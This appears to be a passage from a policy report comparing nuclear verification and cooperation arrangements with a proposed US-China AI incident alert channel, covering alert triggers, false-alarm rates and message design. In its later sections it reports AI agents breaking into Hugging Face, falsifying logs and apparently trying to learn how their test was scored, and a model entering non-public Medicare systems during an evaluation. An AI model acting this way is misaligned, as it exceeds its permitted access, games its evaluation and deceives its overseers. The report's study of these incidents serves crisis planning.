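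The experts proposed letting inspectors learn only whether an object passed a test. A detector would measure the neutrons and gamma rays from a sealed container. A computer inside a shielded box would then check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade (no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. The inspector would see a green or red light but none of the measurements. The engineers called the shielding an information barrier.

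The host worries that such a device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. To guard against leaks, the engineers made the device cut its own power if anyone opened it. To reduce the risk of rigging, they tested it on unclassified plutonium whose properties both sides knew, and let the inspector choose at random between identical devices. Similar fears arise when testers want to learn whether an unreleased AI model is dangerous without seeing its weights.

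Lawyers meanwhile drafted a model agreement under which each country could submit material. The planned sites included a storage facility at Mayak in Russia and another at Savannah River in South Carolina. In September 2002 the new ministers, Spencer Abraham and Alexander Rumyantsev, met the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei. The three declared that the working group had finished its task, but neither country signed the agreement.

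The initiative ended without a quarrel or a stated objection to the method. Thomas Shea, who ran the work at the IAEA, has blamed a loss of political interest after George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin came to power. The timing fits his account, although officials in both countries' weapons complexes had never liked the idea of foreign inspectors, and no treaty obliged either government to continue. Nothing since has shown that the principle was wrong. Russian engineers demonstrated a working device to American colleagues at the weapons laboratory in Sarov in 2009, seven years after the initiative closed. But a demonstration between friendly laboratories does not prove that an inspector could trust a device at a site controlled by a government that wanted to cheat.

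### The American and Chinese laboratories

In the mid-1990s the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories began working with the Chinese institutes that design and study nuclear weapons. They avoided weapon design and worked on subjects such as monitoring a test ban, export controls, and guarding and counting nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system at an institute in Beijing that combined cameras, seals, locks and measuring instruments to show whether anyone had removed material.

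Meanwhile, American investigators had been examining a Chinese document, obtained in 1995, that described features of American warheads, including the W-88, the most modern in the submarine force. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, took up the subject. In its public report of May 1999, which members of both parties had approved unanimously, the committee accused China of stealing design information on seven American warheads and described the laboratories as badly protected. Congress then restricted visits to the laboratories by people from countries it considered sensitive, and the exchanges stopped. China denied the accusation, and it had its own reason to break off contact that month, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade.

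The accusation of Chinese spying was partly right. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work, but they could not separate what it had stolen from what it had learned from publications or worked out for itself. The most famous suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. The government held him in jail for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement, and never charged him with spying for China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised to him. In December 1999 a group of scholars at Stanford, including Wolfgang Panofsky, criticised the Cox report for errors and unsupported claims.

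None of this concerned the technical work. Nobody claimed that the Beijing system failed to detect missing material, and nobody showed that China got the warhead information through the exchanges on guarding such material. For about six years, American specialists had little direct contact with the people who guarded China's nuclear material. The two governments held another such demonstration in Beijing in 2005, after the September 2001 attacks had made terrorists with bomb material a more urgent worry.

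### Why the Russian laboratories lasted longer

The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russian scientists received little pay, and hundreds of tons of weapons material sat in buildings that relied on guards and a police state for security rather than instruments. By 1993 the laboratories were running joint experiments with very strong magnetic fields. In April 1994 they began a programme to fit Russian sites with detectors, locks and accounting systems.

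Siegfried Hecker, who helped start this work as director of Los Alamos, later edited a history of it called *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). The title comes from a Russian official's remark that the two countries were doomed to work together. NATO's bombing of Serbia enraged Moscow in 1999, but the cooperation continued, as it did through the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. It lasted because both governments feared that someone would steal enough nuclear material for a bomb, Russia needed the money, and the scientists on each side knew whom to call.

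The reasons for cooperating weakened before the cooperation stopped. As Russia's economy recovered, its officials resented being treated as recipients of aid, and its security services made it harder for Americans to visit sites. In 2013 Russia let the main legal agreement for American help expire and accepted a narrower one. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department cut back contact, and that December Russia said it would end most of the joint security work on its territory. In October 2016 it suspended a research agreement between the two countries' nuclear agencies, citing American sanctions.

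The programme had done most of its job before it ended for political reasons. The equipment remained, and so did much of what the Russian staff had learned. Russia paid for a growing share of the upkeep itself. But Americans can no longer check whether the systems at Russian sites still work, so the finding that they protected the material has become less certain each year.

### Six cases and six conditions

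The 1958 finding on test detection and the 1994 agreement with North Korea belong in the same comparison. In the table below, "yes" means that a condition was present by the time the arrangement ended or failed, not that it caused the outcome. The last column describes how leaving looked at the time to the government that left.

| Case | Change of government | Spy scandal | Rival experts at home | New data | No body charged with carrying it out | Low cost of leaving |
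|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test detection finding, 1958 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| US-China laboratories, to 1999 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, about spying | Yes | Yes |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Yes, in both countries | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran deal, US exit in 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, about past work | No | Yes |
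| US-Russian laboratories, 1992–2016 | Yes, several times | Yes, twice or more | Partly | No | No | No, until about 2012 |

A new government has not had the experience that persuaded its predecessor to sign an agreement, and its leader may even have campaigned against it, as Trump did against the Iran nuclear deal. An agreement is at risk when all its defenders belong to one party or one leader's circle. The opposition of 58 senators in 2015 was a clearer warning about the Iran deal than anything Iran did. But the Russian laboratory programmes lasted through four American presidents. George W. Bush's staff reviewed them sceptically in 2001, then expanded them after the September attacks gave the administration its own reason to want them.

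A spy scandal makes past contacts look like possible leaks, and an official who defends the exchange looks careless. Managers have reason to worry when an accusation names an institution that takes part in the talks, or when legislators hear of a suspected leak before the laboratory can say what visitors saw. The best counterexample is the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested for spying for Moscow in February 1994. His betrayals had led to the execution of several agents, yet the programme to guard Russian material began two months later. Ames had nothing to do with the laboratories, so nobody could present them as the source of the leak, whereas the suspect in the 1999 scandal worked at Los Alamos.

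Leaders who dislike an agreement seldom challenge its calculations themselves. They need qualified critics to do it, as Edward Teller's colleagues did after 1958. In the Iran debate, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, was among the critics of the inspection terms. Such critics are useful and often right, but problems arise when two groups publish conflicting estimates and nobody arranges a test to settle the difference. Even then, the dispute need not end the agreement. American experts argued for years over whether Soviet explosions had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, until joint measurements in 1988 gave both governments figures they could use.

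New data can show that a finding was wrong, or it can give a government a respectable excuse for leaving an agreement it already wanted to abandon. A finding is most vulnerable when it rests on a few measurements and its text provides no way to revise them. The seismologists who spent twenty years designing the global network for monitoring nuclear tests avoided this problem by running repeated trials before anyone depended on the results, so new data improved the network instead of discrediting it. The Iranian nuclear archive that Israel obtained mostly concerned what Iran had done before the 2015 deal, and that material did not change the calculation of breakout time.

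Without an office to carry it out, an agreement depends on busy ministers remembering it. Early signs of this problem are the lack of a budget, a named director or a date for the first task. The Trilateral Initiative had a capable working group, but the group's job was to design the system, so it had nothing to do once the design was finished. Still, some agreements work without an office. In autumn 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no inspectors and no joint office, and both countries carried out most of what they had promised because each could do its share alone. A strong body also doesn't protect an agreement from a president determined to leave it, since the Iran deal had both a joint commission and IAEA monitoring.

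When leaders consider leaving an agreement, they count the losses they would suffer soon and tend to discount those that come later or fall on others. Officials can check for such near-term losses by asking what their country would lose within a year of leaving. If nobody can answer, only goodwill is keeping the country in. Goodwill can last a long time, however. The US-China Science and Technology Agreement provides no funding, and either government could have let it lapse at each renewal, but it has existed since 1979, although in a much narrower form since 2024.

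The table supports only cautious conclusions. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions that usually appear together. In 2002, for example, North Korea's agreement faced a new American government, new intelligence and an exit that seemed to carry few consequences, all at once, so their effects cannot be separated. Most of the cases are famous because they failed, and the list would miss quiet technical arrangements that nobody attacked. All six concern nuclear matters, where the dangerous material is heavy, rare and measurable. Deciding what counts as a "yes" also involves hindsight, especially in judging the consequences of leaving, which are easy to call minor once somebody has left.

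The clearest pattern comes from the joint work of US and Russian laboratories, which continued through changes of government and spy scandals while both sides were getting something they needed and had offices to run it. This is weak evidence about rivals, because Russia in the 1990s was poor and cooperative in a way that China today is not.

### How the US-China AI dialogue compares

Three of the conditions are clearly present in the AI dialogue. First, no institution carries it out. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*), and neither government has publicly named technical leads. Paul Triolo told VOA that the planned incident channel alone would probably need dedicated technical staff. Second, either country could leave and lose almost nothing, since they share no equipment,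 no budget and no test that either relies on. Third, rival experts in Washington, such as Chris McGuire, doubt that Beijing will bargain honestly over safety.

The talks already face something close to an accusation of spying. The National Security Agency and other American agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation on 8 September, Lim and Kok report, but the governments still met twelve days later. The accusation concerned companies' use of American models over the internet, and nobody has suggested that the dialogue itself leaked anything. The talks would be in a much worse position if investigators traced a leak to an engineer who had attended them, and in 1999 suspicion alone was enough to do such damage.

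New data has not yet undermined a joint AI safety finding, because the experts have not signed one that it could undermine. It is still the most likely reason for a future finding to be set aside. The Iran deal's physicists could assume that uranium would behave the same way in 2025 as in 2015, but engineers testing AI models cannot assume that the next generation will behave like the current one.

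Neither country's government has changed, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, but the dialogue depends on a few people. Scott Bessent, who leads it, says that Trump directed it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If Bessent left the Treasury, the dialogue could lose its main American sponsor without any election. Recent pressure from Democrats in Congress for deeper talks helps because it gives the dialogue supporters outside the president's circle, which the Iran deal lacked.

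Officials can do little about spies or elections, but they can change two of the conditions now. Each government could give a named office a small budget and a first task with a deadline. They could also give each side more to lose by leaving, by making the joint work part of things each country needs anyway. If CAISI used a jointly developed test on American models every month, a president who ended the dialogue would keep the test but lose the Chinese results that showed whether it worked on models built by others.

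## Alert channels and suspended talks in a crisis

A dialogue that survives reviews and elections can still stop in a crisis. Beijing has several times stopped talking to American officials because of Taiwan or a military accident, when the two sides had the most to explain to each other. An incident channel, the standing line one government uses to warn another of a serious AI incident, would have to work at those times.

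### Why contact fails when it is needed

Three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks, one of them on safety at sea, and suspended work with the United States on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. China was holding large exercises around Taiwan that week, so the two navies stopped discussing how to avoid collisions when the risk of a collision was higher. Climate work resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but the military talks did not restart until early 2024.

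In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, Kimmel recalls. China's defence ministry later said it had refused because the Americans, by using force, had not created the right atmosphere. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

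China also broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. Yet in November 2024, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing can evidently suspend one nuclear discussion and conclude another in the same year if its leader wants to.

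Suspending talks is an easy way for a government to show anger. A government that holds talks partly to stabilize the wider relationship, as Geopolitechs thinks China did on AI in 2024, will find it awkward to continue them when relations are bad. American officials tend to value a crisis line most when relations are worst, although they suspend contact too, as when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in 2023 because of a Chinese balloon over the United States.

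Some Chinese officers also suspect that safety arrangements make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, and they would rather the Americans felt some risk. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because Beijing can't deter an escaped AI agent by making its movements riskier.

Sometimes the officials on the other end lack permission to speak. In April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and then landed on Hainan island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but he struggled for hours to get anyone to take his calls. Chinese officials who do not yet know their leaders' position have good reason not to answer. Better-designed alert channels could help with this problem, but only leaders can decide to stop using talks as a signal.

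### What the two governments have said about the AI channel

The agreement is one sentence long. The White House's September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records that the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted the fact sheet almost word for word. The list that China's foreign ministry published has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI".

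American officials have said more. Before the summit, Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of incidents serious enough to count as national security events, Stanciuc reported. In November he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating through the AI dialogue, Xinhua reported. Neither Guo nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit in Global Times described how warnings would work. An article from Tsinghua CISS criticises Beijing for publishing no clear agenda for the dialogue and letting the United States shape many of the proposed topics.

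The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that the White House gave no starting date.

Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving its own models. That would leave out a common case, in which a government does not know whose model is responsible. If an unknown agent is shutting down a hospital in Wuhan, Chinese officials have nothing to report about their own models, and they most urgently need to ask whether the agent is American. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings.

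The two militaries also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, and CBS News reported that both governments had agreed to speed up work on it. If an agent from a civilian laboratory entered a military network, officials could use either line. Unless the governments decide beforehand which one to use, they might wait for messages on different lines.

### How the Cold War lines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link, a pair of teleprinter circuits that opened that August. The designers avoided voice because a leader can be misheard or answer too fast when speaking. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Each also supplied encoding tapes through its embassy.

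Operators tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare or an encyclopaedia, and the Soviet operators sent Russian literature. The tests could reveal breaks in the cable, which a farmer in Finland once ploughed through. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links.

Leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. American aircraft took off to help, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean would not think the planes were joining the war. An AI alert would have to do something similar by explaining an alarming move before the other side has to guess the reason for it.

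The hotline was for leaders, who don't want to hear about every test launch. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following spring. Duty officers work around the clock and exchange standardized notices on matters such as planned missile launches. They do not negotiate or decide anything. Because the traffic is routine, a message doesn't cause alarm just by arriving, and the staff notice quickly if something is wrong with the link.

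Routine notices have also outlasted political quarrels. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped sending the treaty's notifications. But it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Those notices make the Americans less likely to mistake a test for an attack. The comparison with China is imperfect, because Moscow and Washington had spent decades fearing accidental nuclear war, and no AI incident has yet frightened Beijing and Washington nearly as much.

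### Which incidents should set off a warning

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers for an alert. Triolo would expect a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident involving nuclear command systems.

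Any trigger will produce false warnings, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose American companies record 1,000 anomalies a year, such as an agent contacting a server it should not know about, and 10 of them are serious. A screening rule catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5 per cent of the 990 harmless ones. Washington would then send Beijing about 58 warnings a year, about 49 of them false.

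A stricter rule might flag 0.5 per cent of the harmless anomalies, or about 5, but catch only 6 of the serious ones. Officials could also apply the loose rule and then have specialists spend a few hours on each flagged case. The specialists might keep 8 of the 9 real incidents and dismiss all but 5 of the false alarms.

| Rule | Serious incidents reported | Serious incidents missed | False warnings | Chance that a warning is real |
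|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 49 | 16% |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 5 | 55% |
| Loose, then a few hours' review | 8 | 2 | 5 | 62% |

The strict rule sends 44 fewer false warnings than the loose rule but misses three more incidents. If only false warnings and missed incidents mattered, the loose rule would be better whenever missing one serious incident is worse than sending about 15 false warnings, as it surely is when an agent attacks a power grid.

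But under the loose rule, the receiving office would get more than one warning a week, five-sixths of them false, and would start to treat them as routine. If its staff acted promptly on only half, they would catch four or five serious incidents a year, compared with five or six if they acted on nine-tenths of the strict rule's warnings. Each false warning also tells a rival about a harmless mishap at an American company, and the loose rule would produce 49 of these a year.

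Review makes the figures more accurate but takes hours, during which an agent can spread. A two-level system, like the Cold War hotlines, is probably best. Officials would send an alert at once, marked as unconfirmed, whenever an agent seems to be inside the other country's systems. They would review all other cases before sending an alert.

Neither government can check the other's reporting threshold directly, and either could quietly set its own so high that it never had to report anything. They could reduce this problem by giving both teams the same twenty invented incidents and comparing which ones each would report. This would show where the teams disagree without revealing anything about a real company.

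### From the laboratory to the other capital

Warnings to other states depend on what companies report to their own governments, and existing rules require only some of that reporting. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law was not written for foreign alerts, and the office has no channel for warning Beijing. China's formal deadlines are shorter. Since November 2025 its internet regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. But those rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own network, and a Chinese laboratory might argue that they don't cover an agent that escaped and attacked someone else.

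For an AI channel, a company should have to report as soon as it suspects that one of its agents has entered an outside system, even if it does not yet know why. Companies will hesitate if an early report can be used against them in court, so the law could bar courts from treating a prompt report as an admission of fault.

Triolo suggested that the line's technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. CAISI has people who understand agents, but running a night desk would be new work for it. The State Department's risk reduction centre has round-the-clock duty officers who are used to exchanging forms with foreign governments, though they are not AI specialists. It makes sense for the centre to run the line and keep a CAISI engineer on call. China has a similar choice between its foreign ministry, which is used to dealing with foreigners, and its internet regulator,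 which knows more about the models.

The first message should be short and easy to check. It might read: "At 03:10 Washington time, agents built by an American company left a test environment. They are using the 40 internet addresses below and have entered two servers in Guangdong. The company has cancelled their passwords but cannot confirm that all have stopped. We have found no sign that a person directed them. We will send the next update at 07:00."

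The addresses are the most important part of the message because they let Chinese engineers block the agents immediately and give Beijing a reason to believe the warning. A government disguising an attack as an accident would have to either hand over the means of stopping it or withhold some addresses and risk discovery. The message doesn't need to name the model or explain how it escaped. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Companies will report less if they expect their secrets to reach Beijing.

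Proving who sent an alert is harder than in 1963, because software can now imitate an official's voice. AI agents that can forge logs could also try to forge an alert. The line should therefore carry text over equipment that is not connected to the public internet, and the receiver should confirm each alert by replying on the same link with a code the two sides exchanged on paper.

The receiver should first acknowledge the message within, say, fifteen minutes. If Beijing approved a standard reply in advance, such as "received, we are checking", a Chinese duty officer could send it without asking anyone, which would partly solve the problem Prueher faced in 2001. The officer would then pass the addresses to network defenders and send a second reply by an agreed hour, even if there was nothing new to report. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised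 by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Neither government is likely to promise not to retaliate, but each could promise to use the line before publicly blaming the other.

Both offices should test the line daily and run a full exercise at least once a year, including one in which the warning turns out to be false. Kelly and colleagues argue in the title of their article that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Tests create that habit with little effort. If one side stops answering them after a quarrel over Taiwan, the other will also know before an emergency that it needs another channel.

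### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents would probably not have produced an alert under Chan's trigger, because the agents entered a software platform and did not shut down a hospital. It would have met Triolo's trigger, although the company that built the agents and the company they attacked were both American. Bessent's standard, a national security event, is vague enough that an official who did not want to send an embarrassing message could have decided either way.

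China still had a reason to want the warning. Its laboratories publish open-weight models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether the agents had altered those files or taken anyone's passwords.

The timing of the alert would have depended on OpenAI, because only OpenAI could match the activity to its own test. Hugging Face's staff might have noticed an intruder first, but the agents had falsified logs. If the law had given OpenAI 24 hours from its first suspicion to report, and officials another four to write the alert, Beijing would have heard within 28 hours of that suspicion. Under a 15-day limit, Chinese officials might well have learned of it from the news first.

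Waiting for an explanation would have delayed the alert further. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. That finding is reassuring, but nobody could have included it in an alert sent on the first day.

A quieter episode the month before is a better guide to where the trigger should be. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, so the episode would not have met a trigger based on damage. But if the service had belonged to China's health ministry, its engineers would have found an intruder from an American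 company, with no sign of whether a person had sent it. An alert would have been most valuable in the first hours, when the harm was still unknown. The trigger should therefore depend first on whose system the agent has entered, and second on what it did there.

### Protecting the talks from other disputes

An alert line depends on technical talks, where engineers agree on the forms and thresholds it uses. Governments can make those talks harder to suspend in several ways.

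The US and Chinese navies hold working-level talks on maritime safety twice a year, where they go through typical encounters between their ships and aircraft. According to a Reuters report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they met in Hawaii in November 2025 despite months of trade tension, and planned to meet again in 2026. This fixed calendar did not stop China from cancelling the talks in 2022, along with the others. It mainly helps by making a missed meeting obvious and letting both sides resume without either having to ask. The AI dialogue had only a target month for its next exchange.

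**Low publicity.** Beijing gains little by suspending a meeting that the public doesn't know about. But legislators who discover quiet contacts with China may assume the worst, as the 1999 controversy over the laboratory exchanges showed. The presidents have announced the AI dialogue, so it can't be secret, but the engineers' meetings below it could still be held without press statements, as long as the relevant committees in Congress know about them.

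American and Russian laboratory scientists kept working together through several political crises partly because they knew whom to call. Such contacts are less reliable with China, as Prueher found, because a Chinese engineer who answers without permission takes a personal risk. These contacts are more useful if both governments have authorised them in writing.

Experts in unofficial (Track Two) talks can keep meeting while official talks are suspended and carry proposals for ending the suspension, as they did before the military talks resumed, but they can't send or receive an alert on behalf of a state.

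Beijing decided to count the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, Global Times reported. This gives the dialogue powerful patrons in Bessent and He Lifeng, and some protection from disputes over Taiwan, since China's 2022 list of countermeasures did not include trade. The arrangement also withstood a dispute over chips in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November. Washington tightened its chip rules on the 16th, and the presidents still met on the 19th.

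But the two countries are now most likely to clash over trade. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules, which Bessent's Treasury had helped to draft, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent, the dialogue's main American sponsor, is therefore also a party to the dispute most likely to interrupt it.

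The two governments could keep the dialogue with the trade ministers and separate the alert line from it. The line would have its own permanent office on each side and a short written rule that alerts continue even if all other talks stop, as Russia's launch notices did in 2023. The rule could not force a Chinese officer to answer, and the Defense Telephone Link was also set up by written agreement. But the rule would make silence on the line a separate breach, not just one more countermeasure. The separation would be easiest to arrange before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
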